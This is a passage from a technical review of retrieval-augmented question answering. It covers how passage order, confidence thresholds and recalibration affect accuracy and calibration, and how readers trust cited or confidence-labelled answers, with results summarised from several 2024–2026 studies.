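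Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy more. A hard distractor is a passage that lacks the answer but, when shown alone, leads the model to answer more than 80% of the time. The replacement lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 6 points when the hard distractor was in the middle of the five passages and by about 7 when it was at the end. Positions that help a supporting passage therefore also make a distractor more harmful.

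In the second setting, the models received the top five passages from a real search, arranged in different ways.

| Accuracy | Best match first | Best match last | Random order | Best matches in the model's preferred positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

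No arrangement differed significantly from a random one. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to good retrievers ranking both supporting passages and hard distractors near the top, so that moving the best matches to a favoured position promotes both kinds. With the better retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. In the table, putting the best match first was never better than shuffling, which suggests that these models gain little from the ranking itself.

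Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) appear to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Stable-RAG*. They gave Llama-3-8B five passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, kept the supporting passage in one place and rearranged the other four. Rearranging produced a wrong answer in 51% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 86% when it came fourth.

These percentages are hard to interpret, but they are probably the share of questions for which at least one order gave a wrong answer. They can't be the share of all orders that gave a wrong answer, because the model answered about 46% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, even though some of those prompts contained no supporting passage. Counting a question as wrong if any order fails is a harsh standard, and the percentages may include questions that the model gets wrong in every order.

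Both studies can be right, because one measures average accuracy and the other looks for the worst order for each question. If a reshuffle makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, average accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. Zhang and colleagues also compared the original order with a single random shuffle, using models trained or modified in various ways to use passages better. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 5.7 points for the six methods other than their own. An operator can improve average accuracy little by rearranging passages, but the answer to a single question may still depend on an arbitrary order.

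Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this dependence on order by training. They ran each training question through all 120 orders of its five passages, grouped the model's internal states into clusters and had the model write one answer per cluster. They then trained it to prefer the right answer over the wrong ones it gave in other orders. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy over three question sets and two retrievers rose from 45.7% to 52.3%. Preference training that ignored order reached 50.3%, so only about 2 points of the gain came from using different orders. After training, with the supporting passage last, rearranging the others still produced a wrong answer in 73% of cases, down from 84%.

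The largest model in either study has 70 billion parameters, so these results don't show how much position matters in the strongest models of 2026.

### Position and confidence

Far fewer studies have measured how order affects confidence, and some that seem to do so vary something else. For example, in the first version of their paper, from December 2024, Ozaki and colleagues asked whether the order of documents in the prompt improves the calibration of token-probability confidence on medical questions. However, they moved the documents as a block to different points around the question, without changing the order within the block.

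ECE and accuracy both depended on the model and the prompt format, and no placement was best for all models. This is useful to someone writing a prompt template, but it doesn't show whether confidence would change if the first and third documents swapped places.

The published version, from a 2025 workshop on biomedical language processing, shifts the emphasis to the content of documents. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that certain models can judge whether an inserted document relates to the correct answer. Papers that cite this work as evidence of position bias are relying on its results about the block's position.

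A plausible reason the block's position matters is that, in most language models, each token can draw only on the text before it. If the documents come first, the model processes them without using the question. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found a similar effect outside retrieval. It estimates probabilities for a set of possible states from a model's token probabilities. Ordinary rewording left these estimates largely stable, but when the evidence came before the definitions of the states, the estimates counted as equivalent in only 70.8% of cases for one model and 81.3% for the other.

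The model also processes the passages within the block in one direction, so it processes the first without the others as context and the last with all of them. As a check on their experiments with added passages, Liu and colleagues tested how passage order affects stated confidence. They put the supporting passage first, second or last among three. The table averages the results over four question sets.

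| Other two passages | Supporting passage | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | First | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Distractors | Second | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Distractors | Last | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Contradicting | First | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Contradicting | Second | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
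| Contradicting | Last | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Position made almost no difference to calibration with distractors, but with contradicting passages, both models did better when the supporting passage came last. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm from bad passages does not depend on position. This is roughly true for ECE, since an ECE of 0.45 is still very poor.

Llama's AUROC was an exception, rising from 0.43 to 0.60. On Natural Questions, moving the supporting passage from first to last barely changed Llama's ECE (0.48 to 0.47) but raised its AUROC from 0.48 to 0.71. Its confidence figures went from useless to fairly informative about which answers were correct, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed about the same. DeepSeek's AUROC on those questions hardly changed, so the effect may be specific to Llama.

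These are averages too, so a flat ECE does not prove that confidence on each question stayed the same. A cleaner test moves one piece of evidence and measures how the model's reported probability changes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this with ten short items, one piece of evidence and nine neutral fillers. The evidence appears first, fourth, seventh or tenth, and the fillers stay in the same order. A model unaffected by order would report the same probability all four times. The largest shift occurred in a classifier, the only model tested that does not write its probability as text. The study also included two pairs of models that differed only in whether they wrote out their reasoning, and the patterns were similar within each pair. Reasoning may therefore help less here than in the coin task, where it let models count instead of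 relying on an impression.

Token probabilities also depend on order when evidence arrives in steps. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) had a language model estimate an unknown function from a growing set of data points and compared it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever order the points came in, but the language model could end up with different results. The order also affected when the language model's confidence dipped.

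Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only passages without the answer and told it to abstain if the answer was missing. The probability that it answered anyway was 36% to 44% with a hard distractor at the beginning or end, and 28% to 34% with the distractor in between. The distractor's position alone therefore changed how likely the model was to answer.

### Shuffling as a test

Anyone who can prompt the model can check for this problem by shuffling the passages and asking again. If the answer changes, the evidence alone does not determine the model's answer, regardless of its stated confidence.

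Suppose a system asks a model the Mother Love Bone question five times, with the same five passages in a different order each time. The model answers Malfunkshun three times and another band twice, each time with 0.9 confidence. When it names the other band, it leaves at most 0.1 for Malfunkshun, so its average confidence in Malfunkshun is between 0.54 and 0.58, well below the 0.9 it reported for each answer.

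Averaging like this has a guaranteed benefit. Let cⱼ be the confidence in a given answer under order j, let c̄ be the average over m orders, and let y be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(c_j - y)^2 = (\bar{c} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(c_j - \bar{c})^2$$

The left side is the average Brier score from using a single order, and the first term on the right is the score from using the average confidence. The difference is the variance in confidence between orders, so averaging can never do worse than picking an order at random. In the example, the average confidence is 0.58. If Malfunkshun is right, a single order scores 0.33 on average, and the average confidence scores 0.18. This guarantee does not hold for ECE, because averaging can make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

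*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) measured a similar gain on 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages each. Averaging over a limited set of passage orders improved the log score, another proper scoring rule, by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. This means each reference token's probability was roughly 11% higher for Qwen and 1% higher for Llama than with a typical single order. In a separate test on Qwen that shuffled the worked examples in a prompt, averaging improved the log score slightly but did not significantly change accuracy, so order can affect the quality of a model's probabilities even when accuracy barely changes.

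Five passages have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testing every order is impractical. With five passages, the operator can instead move whichever passage is first to the end, four times in a row, so that each passage appears in every position once. The operator should also repeat the question with the order unchanged, because many systems choose their words partly at random and may give a different answer anyway. Only disagreement beyond the level found in these repeats is due to order.

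Agreement between orders is weaker evidence that an answer is right than disagreement is that it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' training questions included some that the model got wrong in all 120 orders, and for some of these a passage contained the right answer. Ten copies of a false press release would also produce the same answer in every order, because shuffling identical passages changes nothing. None of these studies tested whether disagreement between orders predicts a wrong answer better than the model's stated confidence does. Testing this would require only repeated prompts and a set of questions with known answers.

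## Letting the model's confidence decide when to stop retrieving

Each retrieval round takes time, costs money, and can bring in misleading passages, so many systems retrieve only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. If the confidence is high enough, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it fetches more passages and has the model answer again, until the confidence passes the threshold or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

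This design retrieves the least evidence for overconfident models, which most need it to correct their errors. Such a model can pass the threshold with a wrong answer from memory, and then the system retrieves nothing.

*When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in older models. The researchers asked each model for an answer from memory and whether it was certain, and retrieved a document only if it was not. Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 26% of Natural Questions right but reported uncertainty on only 3%, so they left it out of the retrieval test. LLaMA2, which is the same size, triggered retrieval on 15% of questions and got 41% right, compared with 53% when it always received a document. When the prompt warned that it would be punished for being certain and wrong, its retrieval rate rose to 71% and its accuracy to 52%.

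Retrieving selectively did help when the retriever was poor. ChatGPT got 47% right from memory but only 23% when it always received the top result of a word-overlap search. When it received that result only if it was uncertain, it got 45% right.

### Stopping at 70% confidence

Chhikara applied a threshold of 0.7 to the saved answers from the experiment with three retrieval rounds. At each stage, the system returned the answer if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.7, and otherwise went to the next round. After the third round, it withheld the answer if confidence was still below 0.7.

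Mistral Small 4 averaged 0.07 retrievals per HotpotQA question, so it answered at least 93% of them without retrieving any passages. It got 42.1% right, slightly more than the 39.1% it got from memory and about half of the 83.0% it got with all three rounds of retrieval. On the harder MuSiQue questions, it averaged 0.26 retrievals and got 15.9% right, compared with 54.9% with all three rounds.

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B were less overconfident and retrieved more, averaging about 0.4 rounds per question on HotpotQA and 1.1 on MuSiQue. Their accuracy was still 16 to 27 points lower than with all three rounds of retrieval.

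Search agents that decide when to stop can make the same mistake. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) report that an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model stopped before it had found evidence for every step of the question on 51% of HotpotQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions. When they made the agent continue on those HotpotQA questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

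Confidence is also least informative early in a search. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long search tasks, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. Confidence predicted failure poorly until the last few steps, which is too late for a rule meant to reduce the number of searches.

Some agents search too much instead. A 3-billion-parameter agent in Roh and Han's tests used all eight allowed rounds on 78% to 88% of questions. Xie and colleagues found that allowing more searches lowered the accuracy of abstention from 52.3% to 46.3%. A good stopping rule therefore has to prolong some searches and shorten others.

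### Recalibrating the confidence first

One remedy is to correct the model's confidence before comparing it with the threshold. If answers given with 0.75 confidence are right only half the time, the system can replace 0.75 with 0.50, which is below the 0.7 threshold and triggers retrieval.

Chhikara fitted such a correction for each model with isotonic regression on 4,910 separate questions, which the models answered without retrieval. With v for the stated confidence on each question and y for whether the answer was right, the method finds the function φ that solves:

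$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \bigl(\phi(v_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{where } \phi \text{ never decreases}$$

Because φ never decreases as confidence rises, applying it never ranks a less confident answer above a more confident one. The correction therefore changes the confidence values without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In the table, results before each arrow use the stated confidence, and results after it use the corrected confidence. All columns except the last are percentages.

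| | Accuracy of answers given | Questions answered | Right answers, out of all questions | Rounds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Mistral Small 4 | 42.1 → 83.1 | 100 → 55.7 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.9 → 89.0 | 99.6 → 88.5 | 70.7 → 78.7 | 0.44 → 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.9 → 79.9 | 99.9 → 95.0 | 60.9 → 75.9 | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| **MuSiQue** | | | | |
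| Mistral Small 4 | 15.9 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 7.3 | 15.9 → 3.3 | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.9 → 80.3 | 91.4 → 36.0 | 45.6 → 28.9 | 1.16 → 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.7 → 59.5 | 95.4 → 65.3 | 41.7 → 38.8 | 1.10 → 2.14 |

The systems answered fewer questions and retrieved more in all six cases, but the answers they gave were more accurate. On MuSiQue, all three models gave fewer correct answers than before. In the most extreme case, Mistral, the system retrieved nearly all the evidence it could and then withheld 93% of the answers, although over half of Mistral's answers after three rounds were correct.

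Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Over both datasets, Mistral answered 35.7% of the questions correctly with or without the correction, but its wrong answers fell from 64% of all questions to 8%. A hospital might prefer the corrected version for that reason. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible would do better to skip the confidence check and run a single round of retrieval for every question, since Mistral then answers 59% correctly.

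The corrected threshold also did not guarantee 70% accuracy. On MuSiQue, only 45.5% of Mistral's answers and 59.5% of Qwen's were correct. Chhikara had fitted one correction per model to both datasets together, and three quarters of the questions came from HotpotQA.

The correction stopped working as evidence accumulated. Without retrieval, it cut the ECE to between 2.0 and 2.5 points. After round three, it raised the ECE from 15.4 to 23.0 points for Mistral, from 6.1 to 8.0 for GPT-OSS and from 12.8 to 14.6 for Qwen.

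The reason is that retrieval changes how often a confident answer is right. Of the answers that Mistral gave with at least 90% confidence after round three, 79% were correct. The correction had been fitted to answers given without passages, where answers with such high confidence were correct much less often, so it lowered the average confidence from 93% to 56%. Mistral had been 14 points overconfident in these answers, and the correction made it 23 points underconfident. Chhikara suggests using a correction that takes the retrieval stage into account. Fitting one for each round would require labelled answers from every round, preferably with the retriever that the system will use.

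### Medical questions

This kind of correction also requires confidence to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, found that it barely did so on specialist medical questions. They tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the gap between the token probabilities of the two most likely options.

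| | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Retrieval helped most on MedXpertQA, where confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU-Pro, confidence was a good guide to which answers were right, but retrieval slightly lowered accuracy. (She and colleagues call the confidence on the easier sets "well calibrated", but AUROC measures ranking, and they do not report calibration error.)

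They tried five measures of confidence on 200 of the MedXpertQA questions, including stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers. The AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. Retrieving only when confidence was low gave 17.5% to 19.0% accuracy, compared with 19.4% for retrieving at random and 27.0% for always retrieving. Corrections based on calibration research raised AUROC to 0.507 at best on the full set. When they picked the best threshold in hindsight, they ended up retrieving for every question.

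Three question sets are too few to show that confidence generally fails where retrieval is useful. All the retrieved documents came from MedQA's training material, which may explain why they did not help on MMLU-Pro. The model also had much less room to improve on MMLU-Pro, where it already answered four fifths of the questions correctly.

She and her colleagues repeated part of the test with five newer models, using the models' stated confidence. On MedXpertQA, AUROC ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus, so the poor ranking is not limited to one older model. They don't report how much retrieval helped these models, so that half of the pattern remains untested.

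They advise retrieving by default in any field where nobody has checked the model's confidence. This is sensible for medicine, where missing a fact usually does more harm than searching unnecessarily.

### Would another passage change the answer?

Even perfectly calibrated confidence would not be enough to decide when to retrieve. It gives the chance that the current answer is right, but the decision depends on whether another passage is likely to improve that answer. A model may have low confidence in an answer that no passage in the collection would improve, or fairly high confidence in one that a single further passage would correct.

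Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, h the chance that retrieval corrects it if it is wrong, and g the chance that retrieval spoils it if it is right. The expected gain in accuracy is:

$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,h - p\,g$$

If retrieval is free, it is worthwhile as long as p is below h/(h + g). The tests by Dong and colleagues with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA show how much this limit can vary. With five passages from the small pools that usually contained the answer, retrieval corrected 73% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% of the right ones, so the system should retrieve unless the model is at least 91% likely to be right. With five passages from the large Wikipedia index, retrieval corrected 32% and spoiled 24%, and the limit falls to 57%. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would retrieve too little in one case and too much in the other. (This assumes that h and g are the same at every level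 of confidence, which is a simplification.)

### When confidence-based retrieval pays off

Dong and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence can be used to identify the questions that benefit from retrieval. They measured confidence as the token probability of the model's answer from memory, and their confidence-based systems could retrieve zero, one or five passages. Most papers compare a selective system with one that always retrieves many passages. Dong and colleagues used a harder baseline that ignores confidence but has the same limit on the average number of passages. It can retrieve the same number for every question or retrieve for a random share of them.

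When the limit was half a passage per question, using confidence improved accuracy in all seven combinations of model, questions and source, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With so few passages available, it helps to give them to the questions the model is least confident about.

With one or more passages per question, letting the model's confidence decide when to stop gained at most 1.1 points with the pools, and giving every question two or three passages was often better. With Wikipedia, the gain reached 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where the system skipped retrieval for 61% of the questions, which kept bad passages from changing many right answers.

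A short proof in the paper explains the difference. It compares a perfect choice of when to retrieve with the better of two fixed policies, always retrieving and never retrieving. The most that the perfect choice can gain is the share of answers that retrieval corrects or the share that it spoils, whichever is smaller, so skipping retrieval helps little when retrieval rarely spoils an answer. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the maximum gain is 3.7 points with the pools and 13.2 points with Wikipedia.

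The model's confidence was a much better guide to whether to retrieve than to how much to retrieve. Among questions where the first passage changed whether the answer was right, low confidence separated corrections from new errors with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. When retrieval went from one passage to five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58. The retriever's similarity scores did better than confidence at this step in only two of the pool settings, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61.

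Checking confidence also takes time, because the model has to answer every question from memory first. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for retrieving and reading one Wikipedia passage. The system would have to skip retrieval on about 81% of questions to be faster than always reading one passage. When Dong and colleagues compared systems that took equal time, confidence-based retrieval did worse with all the pools but did better in three of the four Wikipedia settings, by 1.0 to 4.4 points. With the larger model, part of that advantage depended on lenient scoring.

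Recalibration changed none of the decisions in these tests, although it cut the ECE for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA from 0.33 to 0.06. Dong and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying them on labelled questions, which works equally well on any confidence scale that keeps the answers in the same order. Calibration mattered in Chhikara's experiment because the threshold was fixed at 0.7 in advance.

Another approach is to predict the benefit of retrieval directly. *Stop-RAG* (2025) trains a controller to estimate how much further retrieval would help, and the controller did better than retrieving for a fixed number of rounds or prompting the model to decide when to stop. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) trains models to predict how much retrieval improves answer quality. *Beyond the Query* (2026), which covers retrieval of audio and video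 as well as text, found that using information about what a system had already retrieved did not reliably lead to better decisions than using the question alone. For audio and video, a signal could predict the benefit of the next step and still not improve decisions.

### Checking the passages instead

Some methods use the retrieved evidence, not the model's confidence, to decide when to stop. Roh and Han's method starts with a list of the facts the answer requires. For the Mother Love Bone question, these would be who died before *Apple* came out and which band he had been in. After each round of retrieval, a small model checks whether the retrieved sentences support each fact, and the search stops once they support all of them.

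When another model wrote the lists from the questions alone, continuing the incomplete searches raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy over all questions by 7.1 points on HotpotQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue. Most of the gain came from searching longer. On the incomplete HotpotQA searches, the agent answered 31.1% of questions correctly when it ran all eight rounds, compared with 32.3% when it stopped once the list was complete.

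The check may be more useful as a warning. In a test that searched all of Wikipedia and used lists taken from the dataset's annotations, it found complete evidence for only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. Answers to those questions were right 39% of the time, compared with 11% overall.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, predict how useful each passage is to a particular model. To create training data, they gave the model one passage at a time and scored the passage on the answer it produced:

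$$u = \frac{a + e}{2}$$

The value a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the passage supports the answer. A small network learns to predict u for new passages, and its highest prediction among the five retrieved passages is the confidence in the final answer.

They tested this with three models on six question sets. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities in 17 of the 18 cases. It also beat a more computationally demanding method, asking the model whether its own answer is true, in 14 cases and tied in one. The advantage was largest on a set that includes questions about things that don't exist. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC there was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for asking the model and 0.51 for token probabilities. Withholding doubtful answers raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy from 65% on all questions to 74%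 on the four fifths with the highest predicted usefulness.

Because the method uses only the highest score, ten copies of a passage count no more than one. But independent confirmation also adds nothing, and the score may be too low when an answer needs two passages, neither of which is enough alone. The network also has to be retrained for each model and type of question.

In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical threshold for accepting passages. They take questions whose source documents they know and set the threshold so that about 90% of the correct passages have retrieval scores above it. The system then removes any passage below the threshold before the model answers. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that rate for new questions only if they resemble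 the ones used to set the threshold.

Geissler and colleagues calculate the threshold from correct passages alone, so it limits how many correct passages the filter rejects, not how many wrong ones it accepts. The guarantee is therefore not, as they describe it, a 90% chance that an accepted passage comes from the right source.

The filter had mixed effects on answers. On ExpertQA, it raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that a judging model rated as consistent from 53.0% to 59.5%. On Natural Questions, it made no difference. On two sets of financial questions, it lowered the share from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%. The retriever often failed to put the correct passage in its top ten on those two sets, so a high score did not indicate a good passage. Geissler and colleagues recommend testing the filter before deployment and not relying on it if it accepts at least one passage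 for far fewer than 90% of the test questions, as happened on the financial sets.

A model that judges its evidence well must also act on that judgment when deciding whether to keep searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that judging results useless rarely led agents to stop searching. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when explicitly told it could, but it did so regardless of the evidence. Several models did as well when told their search budget as they did under an enforced stopping rule, but the budget mostly made them stop when it ran out.

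## How people act on confident answers with sources

Retrieval-augmented systems usually give readers a list of sources with the answer, and sometimes a confidence figure. A miscalibrated answer does harm when a reader acts on a mistake or rejects good advice, so the harm depends on how readers interpret the wording, the citations and any stated probability.

### Checking claims with passages or explanations

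*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that compared reading retrieved passages with reading a model's account of them. Eighty people recruited online each judged whether 20 claims were true. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible, and half were true. The participants were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. For each claim, the other groups also saw ten retrieved passages, ChatGPT's explanation based on those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

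People judged claims correctly 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and people's accuracy depended heavily on whether the verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
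|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages did not significantly improve their accuracy on those claims, although they spent 2.7 minutes per claim, which suggests they read the passages. Many participants said the explanations were convincing because they quoted the passages. Participants who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself.

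Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which Si and colleagues converted to values from 0 to 1. People who had seen any kind of evidence were fairly confident even when their judgment was wrong, averaging above 0.6. These ratings are not probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a calibration error. The two groups who saw passages were more confident than those who saw only ChatGPT's text, whether they were right or wrong.

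The table also implies how accurate a model must be before its explanations are more useful than the passages. If a is the model's accuracy, explanations are better when:

$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1-a)$$

This holds when a is above about 70%. The experiment used GPT-3.5, and newer models are right more often, so explanations probably have a larger advantage now. But that assumes people still accept explanations at the same rates. The experiment's groups were also small.

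### More citations and more trust

*Search Arena* (2025) collected people's preferences between answers from models that search the web. People favoured answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209 in the paper's statistical model, while citing Wikipedia had a small negative coefficient. These are correlations. Models that received more search material cited more sources, so answers with more citations may also be better in other ways.

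*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of how citations affect trust. In the trial, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, either to relevant web pages or to random ones taken from other people's questions. One citation raised trust significantly, but five raised it no more than one did.

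Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for the claim in their abstract that even random citations raised trust. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations covers answers whose citations people had checked, and it shows no significant difference in trust.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links raised trust on average, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. This is what we would expect if few people check the links, because a broken link looks like any other until someone clicks it.

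The effect was significant for only three of the nine questions, those on jobs replaced by AI, police oversight and inflation, and not for those on healthcare or vaccines. Li and Aral measured trust, willingness to share the answer, clicks and time spent, but not decisions, so the study does not show whether an invented link led anyone to make a worse one.

In the trial by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so people probably read the sources for even fewer answers. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. People had less trust in the answers they checked, but that may be because they checked the ones they already doubted.

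Checking appears more common in surveys. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they verified its answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The 95% could include people who check only one answer in ten.

### What readers think a confidence figure means

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question on a medicine's side effects. One version showed confidence of 85% for one reply and 30% for another. Some participants took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several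 switched between meanings during the interview.

Calibration research assumes that readers take a confidence figure as the chance that the answer is right. A reader who takes 85% to mean that the answer closely follows its source could be misled even by a perfectly calibrated figure, because an answer can closely follow a source that is wrong.

In the main experiment, 5,151 people each saw one conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong and came with a confidence indicator, source labels, both or neither. The indicators slightly affected people's impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Participants rated someone else's conversation, so people with a real medical problem might respond differently.

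### Predicting whether the reader will be right

Most systems report confidence in the model's answer. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* presents CalibRAG, which instead predicts whether the user will decide correctly after reading text based on a particular document.

To create the training data, a model turns each question into an open-ended request. For a question about whether to take melatonin for jet lag, it might request a paragraph on how melatonin affects jet lag. A retriever finds 20 documents, and a language model writes guidance from each one. For each piece of guidance, a simulated user reads it and answers the original question ten times, and another model grades the answers. If seven are right, the document gets a label b of 0.7 for that request.

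The forecasting function, f, learns to predict these labels by minimizing:

$$-\sum \bigl[\, b \log f(t,q,d) + (1-b)\log\bigl(1-f(t,q,d)\bigr) \bigr]$$

Here q is the request, d is the document, and t sets how random the simulated user's answers are. This is the log score, a proper scoring rule.

For each new question, the system retrieves 20 documents and f scores each one. If none scores at least 0.5, the system can reword the request and search again. It then writes guidance from the highest-scoring document and shows that document's score as the confidence. In one example, the question was which kind of bug lives on the American sweetgum tree, and the correct answer was a moth. The ordinary retriever's top result was about a cockroach, but CalibRAG chose a document naming the gypsy moth and gave a confidence of 81%.

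The table shows results on WebQA, a general question set, with word-overlap search. The comparison model had learned to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, retriever's order | 36.0% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Comparison model, documents reordered by its confidence | 42.4% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| CalibRAG, retriever's order | 42.0% | 0.08 | 0.76 |
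| CalibRAG, documents reordered by f | 43.8% | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Almost all of the improvement in calibration came from the forecasting function rather than from choosing better documents. Reordering the documents raised CalibRAG's accuracy by only 1.8 points. Without reordering, its accuracy was still 6 points above the comparison model's, perhaps because a better confidence figure helped the simulated user decide when to accept the guidance.

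CalibRAG was less well calibrated on medical questions, which were not part of its training. Its ECE was 0.24 on BioASQ and 0.23 on PubMedQA, although the other methods did worse. On MMLU-Med, its ECE averaged 0.06 but varied widely between training runs.

All the users in these tests were language models. The paper uses the randomness setting to represent a person's tolerance of risk, but it offers no evidence that the two are related. A real reader might know something about the subject, distrust the figure or open the source. The forecast also uses one document at a time, so it can't account for documents that disagree with or copy one another.

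### Putting the probability into words

Many chatbots don't state their confidence as a number, so readers have to judge it from phrases such as "probably" or "I believe". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (May 2026), Yeh, Dong and colleagues proposed a way to choose these phrases to match a calibrated probability. Their method retrieves hedging phrases rather than evidence.

The method begins with a dictionary of phrases. A model writes 20 sentences with each phrase, and three small language models rate how confident each sentence sounds. The dictionary stores both the average and the spread of the ratings because readers interpret the same phrase differently.

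To find out how confident an answer should sound, the system can ask the question 20 times and measure how many of the answers agree. It corrects this figure, μ, with a curve fitted to questions with known answers:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, σ turns the result back into a probability, and w and b are the fitted constants. The system then looks up the five phrases closest to the corrected confidence, and a model uses them to rewrite the answer. An answer with a corrected confidence of 60% might begin with "probably".

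The table gives the average ECE of the wording for five models, using agreement between repeated answers as the confidence signal.

| | Original answer | Model told to hedge | Calibrated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

SQuAD 2.0 is the closest of these to retrieval because the prompt includes a passage. Telling the models to hedge when unsure barely helped there, so the lack of such an instruction doesn't fully explain the problem.

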